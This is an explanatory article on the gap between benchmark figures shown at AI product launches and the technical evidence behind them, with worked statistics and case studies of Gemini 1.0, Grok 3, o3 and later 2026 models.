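# Benchmark Claims at AI Product Launches and the Technical Evidence Behind Them

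## What a launch figure says and what a technical evaluation adds

Companies usually announce artificial intelligence (AI) products with numbers, such as the share of coding problems a new language model solved, or a chart showing that it outscored its rivals. Most of these numbers come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 studies critical of benchmarking. The review, carried out at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes benchmarks as central to the marketing of new models and, increasingly, to regulation such as the European Union's AI Act.

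A launch figure is a number that a company uses to present a product in a keynote, livestream, advertisement or release announcement. The number comes from an experiment with many settings, which software developers need to know if they want to build on the product. Developer-grade evidence is an evaluation published in enough detail for a technical reader to judge, compare and repeat it. Since 2023, launches by Google, xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Apple have led to public disputes about the gap between what the audience saw and what the technical record supported.

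### How a score comes about

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI published in August 2024, shows the basic procedure. It has 500 problems, each taken from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the report or request, along with the code from before human programmers resolved it, and writes a change. The evaluator then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some failed on the old code and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass. A problem counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the share of attempted problems that the model solved.

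The evaluator makes a series of choices between selecting the task set and calculating that final average. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, has traced these choices, starting with the prompt. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, four common software packages word the instructions differently, and their default "temperature", which controls the randomness of answers, ranges from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one OpenAI model, its average moved between 74% and 80%. With so few questions, chance alone could explain that spread.

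The harness, or scaffold, matters more. It is the software around a model during a test, and it supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing only the harness made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The effect can be far larger on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% in the standard harness and nearly 100% with a custom adapter (Buntz, 2026). The connection to the model can also affect the score. The developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on one benchmark between its own programming interface and the generic one.

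Evaluators can grade multiple-choice answers by matching a letter, but they often use a second language model to judge open-ended answers. Strict matching gives no credit to answers in the wrong format, which is why Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's runs, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

A developer's scores for its own model (first-party results) can differ from scores measured by anyone else (third-party results) without either side having made a mistake. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model of October 2024, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often do not publish their prompt and temperature.

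### From the stage to the system card

A large launch includes material for several audiences. The keynote or livestream, for customers, investors and the press, has room for a few figures and some demonstrations. The release announcement, usually a web page, has more tables and some notes for prospective users and buyers. A developer post or documentation page lists the model's exact identifier, price and settings for programmers. In the system card, also called a model card, the developer reports the model's tests, limits and risks at release; safety researchers and outside evaluators read it most closely. Some companies also publish a technical report for researchers, with more on how they built and tested the model.

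OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement presents its headline scores without the test conditions that appear further down. It opens with scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100% on three benchmarks. Far below, under the last table, OpenAI says that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is the setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers. OpenAI also says that it ran the tests in its research environment or through its programming interface, which may behave slightly differently from the ChatGPT that customers use. Seventeen numbered footnotes follow. In one, OpenAI says that it lifted the six-hour time limit on a cybersecurity test for its own models. In another, it attributes its older model's score of 5.5% on a different security test to a cap on the number of steps, and says that the model reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits.

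Most people learn about a launch from press coverage. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) repeated the main scores without these conditions, but warned that nobody had independently reproduced them at release. It also said that OpenAI was comparing Astra with its own previous system and not with the latest models from Anthropic or Google, although the announcement's tables include three Claude models and one Google model.

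System cards hold much of the missing detail. The card for Claude Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, runs past 250 pages. Digital Applied (2026), a technology blog, used it to list the baseline conditions for the coding scores: the models ran at maximum effort, scores were averaged over five trials, and rivals' figures were copied from the rivals' own documents, not rerun. System cards can also be corrected after launch, and someone who saw only the launch has no reason to come across the corrections. Two days after release, the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) recorded that Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark at "high" effort, not "max", and that several charts had been labeled with the wrong sibling's name.

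### What "75% on a 500-task coding test" leaves open

Suppose a company announces that its new model scored 75% on a 500-task coding test. A developer deciding whether to use the model still has many questions to ask.

A benchmark score can depend on which version of a model was tested. Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. In figures compiled by R&D World (2026), Fable 5 scored 84.3% on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. The safeguards also complicated outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when they flagged a request in Anthropic's coding tool, an older model answered instead, and the tool recorded the switch only in a separate log. Evaluators had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 alone or the product as customers would use it.

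A launch score may cover only part of a benchmark. OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 358 of those 477 would score 75%, but if it failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 71.6%.

A benchmark score depends partly on how many answers the model gives to each task. A single-attempt score, written pass@1, is the share of tasks the model solves with one answer each. For a majority-vote score, the evaluator draws many answers to each task and counts only the most common one; cons@64 means a vote among 64 answers. If a model gets a mathematics question right on 40 tries out of 100 and its other answers are widely scattered, one attempt earns 0.4 points on average, while a vote among 64 answers is almost certain to be right. If the model's most common answer is wrong, voting lowers the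 expected score. The gain from voting depends on the task. In a test of models as judges of biomedical papers, *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) found that a ten-answer vote beat a single run in only 14 of 64 configurations, with average gains under 0.3 percentage points.

A more generous rule counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. On a reverse-engineering test, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.9% and 68.7%. Comparing the models is fair when both get the same number of attempts. A chart that compared Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score would show a lead of 43 points instead of the 32 points at one attempt each, even though both scores are correct.

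Tools, effort and cost should be considered together because a model with more tools and more time to reason usually costs more to run. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five effort settings for the one model. On the firm's tests, the cheapest setting cost $1.42 per task and took 3.6 minutes, while the most capable cost $6.24 and took 22 minutes. A developer who budgets for the cheapest setting should not expect the score of the most capable one. If the company launching the model names a rival, the developer also needs a comparison in which both systems had the same tasks, prompts, attempts and tools.

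A technical evaluation can also check for contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model the company probed could reproduce the original human fix, or exact wording from the problem, for at least some tasks. OpenAI also had engineers audit 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, such as tests that required a function name the task never mentioned. By June 2026, according to figures from R&D World, Mythos 5 had reached 95.5%, which means it failed only about 22 problems and must have passed at least about 59 of the flawed ones. This does not prove that it had seen the answers, because a strong model can sometimes guess what a hidden test requires,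 but the last points on the scale clearly measure something other than skill at fixing bugs.

Finally, how precise is the 75%? The standard error measures how much a score would vary by chance if the test were repeated with similar questions. When every task is simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n the number of tasks. Here that is √(0.75 × 0.25/500), or about 0.019, which is 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so roughly plus or minus 3.8 points: from 71.2% to 78.8%.

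Now suppose the chart shows a rival at 72%. The standard error of a difference is

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

where r is the correlation between the two models' results, task by task. If the company publishes only the two totals, a reader has to leave out the last term, and the three-point lead has an interval from about −2.5 to +8.5. Models tend to find the same questions hard, however. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) puts the correlation between frontier models at 0.3 to 0.7 on popular benchmarks. At 0.5 the interval narrows to between −0.9 and +6.9, which still includes no lead at all, and only around 0.7 does the lead reach the edge of statistical significance. A company that published results for each task would let outsiders do this calculation properly.

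The formula assumes that questions are independent. Miller found that when several questions shared one reading passage, the correct standard error could be three times the simple one. Coding tasks from a handful of projects may have a milder form of this problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this kind of estimate also fails on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. No error bar accounts for faulty tests or contamination. When developers do draw error bars, they commonly show one standard error each way, as *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out. These bars have only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but readers tend to treat them as nearly certain to do so.

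### True numbers that mislead

A company can publish a correct number and still leave its audience with a wrong belief. This happens in four main ways.

Launch figures are selective, because the company runs many tests and shows the best results. OpenAI's announcement calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and opens with benchmarks on which it excels. Tables further down show it scoring 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, against 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Researchers have measured which benchmarks companies highlighted across 139 model launches in 2025. Reporting the best of several settings is a less visible form of selection. If five effort settings were equally good and each score carried an independent error of 1.9 points, the highest of the five would overstate the model's performance by a little over 2 points on average.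 The real bias would be smaller, because the runs share the same questions.

Launch figures may also compare systems tested under unequal conditions. One system may get more attempts, a longer time limit or a better harness than another. Sometimes even the tasks differ. According to a note in the benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, from November 2026, each company's score on one cybersecurity test is based on its own unique tasks, so those scores are not directly comparable even though they use the same unit.

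The number may also come from a different system than the one on sale. Several cells in the same table show results for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5.2. Anthropic labels those cells, but a reader who looks only at the column heading will miss the label.

A launch claim can also describe a broader ability than the benchmark tested. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability that people say it measures. A score of 75% on bug reports from 12 Python projects is evidence of how well a model fixes bugs in similar Python projects, but weak evidence that it can design a new system in another language or work out what a client wants.

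A false number is a different problem from any of these. If the model solved 355 of the 500 tasks, or 71%, and the company announced 75%, the claim would be wrong under any conditions, and a full record of the run would show the error. A third problem arises when a company demonstrates or advertises a feature that does not yet exist. Customers cannot use it, and there may be no test result to check. In advertising, the relevant standard for factual claims is substantiation, which means that an advertiser must have evidence for a claim before making it.

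Companies have honest reasons to simplify. A keynote lasts an hour or two, which is too short to read seventeen footnotes aloud, and most of its audience has never heard of a harness. Some comparisons are also hard to make. OpenAI, for example, left two Claude models out of three biology and chemistry tests because the models refused most of the questions. Lay readers get little help elsewhere. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is mainly for technical staff, though NIST hopes that business and procurement readers will also benefit. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, left the interpretation of results out of its own guidance. Still, some test conditions are short enough to print under a bar chart, such as "One attempt, maximum effort, our own harness."

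## Gemini 1.0 and Grok 3: many attempts compared with one

Google launched its Gemini 1.0 models in December 2023, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 3 in February 2025. Both companies have since replaced these models several times, so the rankings don't show which system is better today. At each launch, the company compared its own model's score, built from many answers per question, with a rival's score from one answer per question. Both companies published enough figures for readers to redo the comparison.

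### Google's 90% on MMLU

Google's headline figure for Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini 1.0 model, was 90.0% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test covering 57 subjects, and its creators put human expert performance at 89.8%. In the technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Google's Gemini Team called Ultra the first model to exceed that score.

The two scores came from different procedures. GPT-4's was a "5-shot" score, meaning that the evaluator put five worked examples in the prompt before the question and took the model's one answer. For Ultra, Google drew 32 "chains of thought" per question and combined them into one final answer. Each chain is a separate attempt in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Under the 5-shot procedure, Ultra scored 83.7%, 2.7 percentage points below GPT-4. Google printed the 83.7% in the same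 table as the 90%. *Google’s Multimodal Challenger*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, pointed out that GPT-4 was more accurate under the 5-shot procedure.

### What a vote does to a score

If a model answers a two-choice question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will be right 64.8% of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, which add up to 0.648. With 63 answers, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the same result for juries in 1785. Voting raises accuracy without changing the model, by filtering out much of the randomness in its answers.

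By the same arithmetic, voting can also lower accuracy. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a vote of three lowers that to 35.2%, and a vote of 63 lowers it to about 5%. This can happen when a question contains a trap that usually leads the model to a wrong answer, or when the model consistently makes the same error.

With more than two options, the right answer wins if it gets more votes than any other, even without a majority. This matters a great deal in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students that AI companies use as a benchmark. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the wrong votes can be split among many different answers.

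Voting can widen the gap between two models' scores over a whole benchmark. Imagine 100 questions with two options each. Model A has a 60% chance of answering correctly on 70 of them and a 40% chance on the other 30, while model B has a 60% chance on only 30 and a 40% chance on 70. With one answer per question, A scores 54% on average and B scores 46%. If each model instead answers every question 63 times and its most common answer counts, A scores about 68% and B about 32%. A's lead grows from 8 points to about 36 with no change to either model.

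### How Google combined the 32 answers

Google did not use a plain vote for its headline. *Gemini* introduced a new method called "uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought", which works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 chains of thought, each ending in one of the four options.
2. The evaluation software counts how many chains ended in each option.
3. If the most common option's share is above a preset threshold, that option becomes the answer.
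4. Otherwise the software ignores the chains and uses the "greedy" answer, which the model gives without written reasoning by always choosing the most probable continuation.

With a threshold of 60%, for example, the final answer is B if 24 of the 32 chains (75%) end in B. If only 14 (44%) do, the model's greedy answer counts instead, even if it is C. Google set the threshold separately for each model, using validation questions that were not part of the test. It reasoned that when a model's chains of thought often disagree, they may do worse than its direct answer.

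Google also ran this method on GPT-4 through OpenAI's API and published the results of the simpler methods in an appendix, for a total of four comparisons on MMLU.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) |
| One greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains of thought, no routing | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 chains of thought, with routing | 90.0% | 87.3% |

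Ultra leads only in the last row. The second row is effectively a tie, because MMLU has about 14,000 test questions and each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The other gaps are too large for chance in the choice of questions to explain. The claim about human experts is much weaker, because Ultra's exact score of 90.04% passed the 89.8% mark by about one standard error, and only with routing.

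A method that switches between an 84% procedure and an 85% procedure can score 90% if it uses each on questions where that procedure does better. The routed score differs from the plain 32-chain score only on questions where the chains disagreed too much and the method used the greedy answer instead. To raise the overall score by 5 points, the greedy answer must have been far more accurate than the vote on those questions. If they made up a fifth of the test, for example, its accuracy on them must have been 25 points higher. Ultra was apparently bad at reasoning through some questions that it could answer directly. GPT-4 did not have this weakness, so it gained nothing from the routing.

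The last row compares the models like for like in a narrow sense, since both had the same number of attempts and each had its own tuned threshold. But Google had developed the method and chose it for the headline because Ultra scored highest with it. The 86.4% that Google set beside Ultra's 90% was GPT-4's score under a different method. A developer who planned to ask each question once would have learned more from the first two rows.

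Google also relied on votes for MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images. It said that Ultra beat the previous best model by more than 5 points, but this compared Ultra's 62.4% from a vote among 32 attempts with 56.8% from one attempt by GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. With one attempt each, Ultra led by 2.6 points. The vote also increased the number of disciplines in which Ultra led from four out of six to five, because it raised Ultra's business score from 56.7% to 62.7%, above GPT-4V's 59.3%. Google's table labeled which scores came from votes and which came from one attempt.

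### An independent test of Gemini Pro

Outsiders could not check the 90% at launch because Google had not yet released Ultra. They could, however, test the mid-sized Gemini Pro, which Google had presented as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave Pro and three other models the same prompts. They decided against voting because it costs much more and "may not be feasible in many scenarios".

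Using five worked examples and one answer, they measured 65.2% for Pro on MMLU, compared with Google's 71.8%. The score fell to 62.1% when the model first wrote out a single chain of thought. Google's highest figure for Pro was 79.1%, from eight chains with routing. Pro's MMLU score therefore ranged from 62% to 79%, depending on who tested it and how.

Akter and colleagues also found a different ranking. Google's table put Pro slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 on MMLU with five worked examples, 71.8% to 70%, but they found GPT-3.5 Turbo ahead, 67.8% to 65.2%. The change was larger on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Google had compared 86.5% for Pro, from a vote among 32 answers, with 57.1% for GPT-3.5, from five worked examples. Using the same prompts and one answer per problem for both models, Akter and colleagues measured 76.4% for Pro and 78.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Voting cannot explain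 the whole change, because GPT-3.5's score was about 21 points higher than in Google's table. A newer version of the model and different prompts may both have contributed.

Akter and colleagues measured an MMLU score for Pro that was 6.6 points lower than Google's, and they attributed the gap to sensitivity to prompts. Their scoring was also strict. They counted only the first character of the response as the answer, so a correct letter later in the response earned nothing. They also noticed that Pro chose option D far too often. On the other hand, they had switched off Google's safety filters, which were on by default for customers. With the filters on, Pro responded to only 28% of the questions in MMLU's section on human sexuality.

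*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) cites the 6.6-point gap in a discussion of selective reporting by AI companies. The gap is weak evidence of selective reporting because Google had not released its exact evaluation details or the model's answers. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it had picked a prompt that favored its model or simply a different one.

### The "Hands-on with Gemini" video

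Google also released a video in which a Gemini model seemed to hold a live conversation. A synthesized voice commented as a person drew, made hand gestures and performed a coin trick. When the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked how the video was made, Google said it had used "still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text" (Deseret News, 2023). The model had received no speech or moving video, and it had replied in text. According to *Google’s Multimodal Challenger*, the video also left out some of the prompts.

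Google had disclosed part of this from the start. TechRadar's *That mind-blowing Gemini AI demo was staged, Google admits* quotes the video's YouTube description, which said that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the model's outputs. A viewer who read this would expect the real conversation to be slower and wordier, but still spoken. A separate post for developers gave a fuller account. Oriol Vinyals, one of the Gemini project's leaders, pointed to that post in a December 7 message, reproduced by Android Authority, and said it had appeared the day before.

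Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of its Bard chatbot, defended the video a few days later at a conference held by Fortune (2023). "The video is completely real," Hsiao said, adding that all the prompts and responses were real and that Google had shortened parts for brevity. Her defense answers a charge that Google had invented the model's replies, but not Olson's point that the video showed a way of using Gemini that did not exist at the time. The Decoder (2023) harshly criticized the staging, but later added that Gemini Pro and Ultra had the underlying abilities such a product would need.

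### Grok 3 and the AIME 2025 chart

Musk and xAI engineers introduced Grok 3 in a livestream on X on February 17, 2025. Musk said it outperformed rivals such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 in mathematics, science and coding, according to Columbia Journalism Review. In *Go Grok Yourself*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that xAI had published only a handful of benchmarks and no model card, and that developers could not yet use the model through an API. Mowshowitz also quoted a user who noticed that OpenAI's o3 was missing from the livestream chart. OpenAI had announced o3 two months earlier but had not released it, and some of the announced results came from very expensive high-compute runs.

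The main dispute was about scores on the 2025 AIME. xAI's chart gave Grok 3 93.3% and the smaller Grok 3 mini 90.8%, both above the 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its "high" effort setting. The Grok scores used the majority answer from 64 attempts (cons@64), while the o3-mini score was for a single attempt. The chart had no majority-vote score for o3-mini. xAI had also published single-attempt scores for its own models, as Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports.

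| Model | Single attempt | Vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not shown |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

With one attempt each, the order is reversed and the OpenAI model comes first. The vote also changed the order of xAI's own two models. Grok 3 gained 16 points from it and Grok 3 mini about 9, which suggests that Grok 3 was less consistent but that its most common answer was right more often. To match Grok 3's 93.3%, o3-mini would have needed to gain 6.7 points, less than either Grok model gained, but the chart doesn't show whether it would have. The two 2025 AIME papers have only 30 questions in total, so even the 9-point gap between Grok 3 and o3-mini at one attempt amounts to fewer than three questions.

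xAI did not hide its method. Its announcement two days later, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), attributes the 93.3% to "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". But that means little to a reader who does not know the notation, and the scores in the next sentences have no such label. The light-blue part of the chart's bars also needed explaining. LatestLY (2025) reproduces a post from February 18 by a user who was still guessing what it meant, and who concluded that without it Grok 3 was only about as good as OpenAI's older o1. Customers could press a "Think" button to make Grok 3 reason for longer, but the announcement mentioned no option that would ask a question 64 times and take a vote.

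Boris Power of OpenAI accused the Grok team on X of having "cheat[ed] and deceive[d]" in its evaluations, and wrote that o3-mini was better than Grok 3 in every one. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used". OpenAI had published a similar chart that mixed single attempts with votes, but Data Phoenix explains that OpenAI used its chart to show that o3-mini (high) with one attempt beat its own older o1 even when o1 had a vote among 64 attempts. Giving the extra attempts to the losing model made o3-mini's lead more convincing, whereas xAI gave them to Grok 3, the winner in its chart.

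Power's accusation also went too far, at least if it covered the whole Grok 3 family. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, also from The Batch, reports that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini (high) on the previous year's AIME, the science test GPQA and the coding test LiveCodeBench. xAI could have made a respectable case for its smaller model using only single-attempt scores.

Others in the argument on X questioned whether "one attempt" was a fair unit. At high effort, o3-mini may write a very long chain of reasoning before it gives its one answer, and that could cost as much as several shorter attempts by another model. This is a good objection to treating single-attempt scores as equal in cost, but it does not justify xAI's chart, which gave no information about cost either.

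### What later launches disclose about attempts

xAI separated its scores more clearly at its next major launch. For Grok 4, in July 2025, Scientific American reported 25.4% for the model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% with several agents working together. Customers could buy the multi-agent version, for $300 a month instead of $30, so the highest score belonged to a product on sale. Independent results also followed. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* combined outside tests on several competitions, including the 2025 AIME, and gave Grok 4 88%, against 85% for the previous leaders, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini (high).

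Disclosure in 2026 is better but uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic stated the number of attempts behind some of their scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's five-trial average is still a single-attempt score, because no trial can correct another, but averaging makes it more precise. In August 2026, xAI published a table for Grok 4.6 covering four models and ten benchmarks. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026) found that competitors had the best score on seven of the ten. xAI said in a footnote that it used the best scores available for rivals from their developers or the public record. This is generous to the rivals, but the footnote does not give the number of attempts behind each score.

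People who need a system to work every time would want a stricter measure than any of these. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite research in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, the agent would have succeeded eight times in a row less than 2% of the time, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also run their own benchmark, which tests leading models on the same questions every day. In the second half of August 2026, the top three models often changed places from one day to the next, and a single score measured at launch cannot show such changes.

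## OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4: tested versions that customers did not get

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, and Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Both companies promoted them with scores from versions that customers never received. Outsiders later ran the released versions on the same benchmarks, so the scores can be compared directly. Both models are now outdated. OpenAI has moved on to GPT-6, and Meta abandoned the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, before releasing it, according to Lockwood in *Llama 4*.

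### The December 2024 preview of o3

OpenAI presented o3 on December 20, 2024, in the last of twelve daily livestreams. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, presented scores on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath a month earlier, none of the six leading models it tested could solve more than 2% of the problems. Chen said o3 had solved over 25% "in aggressive test time settings", according to an automatic transcript, Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*.

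Test-time settings control how much computing power a model uses to produce an answer. Chen did not say how much o3 had used, but OpenAI's chart also showed a much lower figure. *o3*, a post published at the time on the forum LessWrong, describes a bar with a dark section ending at about 7% and a light section ending at 25%, and says OpenAI did not explain the light section. The post's author guessed that the dark section showed single attempts and the light section something like a majority vote among 128 answers.

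Viewers learned that o3 was unfinished. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the start that the company was not launching it that day, and later that it would follow a smaller model, o3-mini, early in the new year. The presenters mentioned more safety training before release, but said nothing to suggest that the released version would score much lower.

They also said that the problems would take professional mathematicians hours or even days. That was true of many, but according to an update to *o3*, about a quarter of FrontierMath was at the level of undergraduate courses or the International Mathematical Olympiad. In principle, a model could have scored 25% by solving only the easiest problems.

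A gap between OpenAI's scores and independent results had already appeared with o3-mini. OpenAI reported that, with high effort and a Python tool, the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt, including more than 28% of the hardest problems. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that Epoch AI's own test gave 11%. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI commented that the o3 and o3-mini announcements each had two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI did not know what the higher scores meant. Glazer was "pretty sure" that the public could not get that performance from the model. A note added to the post by mid-March 2025 attributed most of the o3-mini gap to OpenAI's use of its best internal version.

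### The April 2025 release and Epoch AI's 10%

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI published a FrontierMath score of about 10% for the model two days later. The smaller o4-mini, released alongside it, scored 15% to 19%.

Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's runs, so it could only list possible causes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, may have used more computing power, and tested on a different set of problems. OpenAI used the November 2024 version, which had 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290 problems from a February 2025 version.

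Chance does not plausibly explain the 15-point gap, which is about four times the standard error of the difference. The standard error is about 3.2 percentage points for a score of 25% on 180 problems and about 1.8 points for a score of 10% on 290 problems.

The change in the problem set cannot account for the whole gap either. A quarter of the older 180 problems is 45. If the larger set included all 180, and o3 had solved the same 45 and none of the new ones, it would still have scored 15.5%. The remaining explanations are the harness, the computing power and the model itself.

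Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, confirmed that the model had changed. Candid.Technology reports that, according to Zhou, OpenAI optimized the released version for speed and real-world use to make it "more cost efficient [and] more useful in general". That is a sensible change to make to a product, but it means the 25% score came from a different version than the one OpenAI released.

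The 7% in OpenAI's chart was a much better forecast of the later 10% score. The two problem sets were small enough that chance could explain the difference. A developer who noticed the dark part of the bar and correctly guessed its meaning would have had a fair idea of what score to expect.

Epoch AI's figure also depended on its settings. Its harness lets a model write and run Python code, but ends the attempt when the model has used a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In November 2025 Epoch AI made this limit ten times larger because newer models kept reaching it. The original settings were reasonable, but a developer who paid for longer reasoning might have scored somewhat higher than 10%.

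### Two versions of o3 on ARC-AGI-1

The better-documented comparison comes from ARC-AGI-1, because the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation itself tested both versions of o3. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The foundation used its "semi-private" set of 100 tasks both times.

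| Version of o3 | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low effort | 41% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% |
| Released, April 2025 | High effort | Too few answers to score |

The foundation's president announced both preview scores on the livestream and said that 87.5% exceeded the 85% threshold for human performance. The livestream omitted the number of samples and the cost, which ARC Prize published the same day in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The larger run used about 172 times as much computing power as the smaller one. It cost about $4,560 per task, at prices that the foundation has since updated, while people had done such tasks for roughly $5 each. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of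 the benchmark's public training set. The foundation had not tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists five differences between the preview and the released o3, based largely on what OpenAI had told the foundation. The released o3 was a different model, accepted images as input, and had less computing power available. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC tasks and had tuned it for chat and other products. The two tests cannot show how much each difference contributed to the lower score.

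Missing answers explain only a small part of the drop. At medium effort, the released model returned 93 of 100 answers, and the foundation counted the other seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, still well below the preview's lower result.

At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 tasks and got 82% of them right. The foundation kept this result off its leaderboard because the tasks o3 answered first tended to be easier. Reporting the result as "82% on ARC-AGI-1" would have made the released model seem to match the preview. Even at medium effort, o3 was the strongest publicly available model the foundation had tested, so OpenAI had a good result to announce without the preview's numbers.

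### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath, and few people knew this when the benchmark appeared in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a 50-problem "holdout" set that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before the o3 livestream. It then announced the partnership but did not mention OpenAI's ownership or access until it published the clarification.

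Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. By January 21, 2025, Fortune (2025) was calling it "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted the organization should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership from the start, especially with the mathematicians. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the material.

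Access to the solutions made contamination possible, but it does not show that any occurred. The released o3's 10% score is some evidence against it, since a model that had memorized the solutions should have solved many more problems. The score is weaker evidence about the preview, which was a different model. Results on the holdout set could have settled whether contamination occurred, but *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* noted in early 2025 that none seemed to be public. The word "private" in the name of Epoch AI's 290-problem set was unclear, since it meant that the problems were hidden from the public but not from OpenAI.

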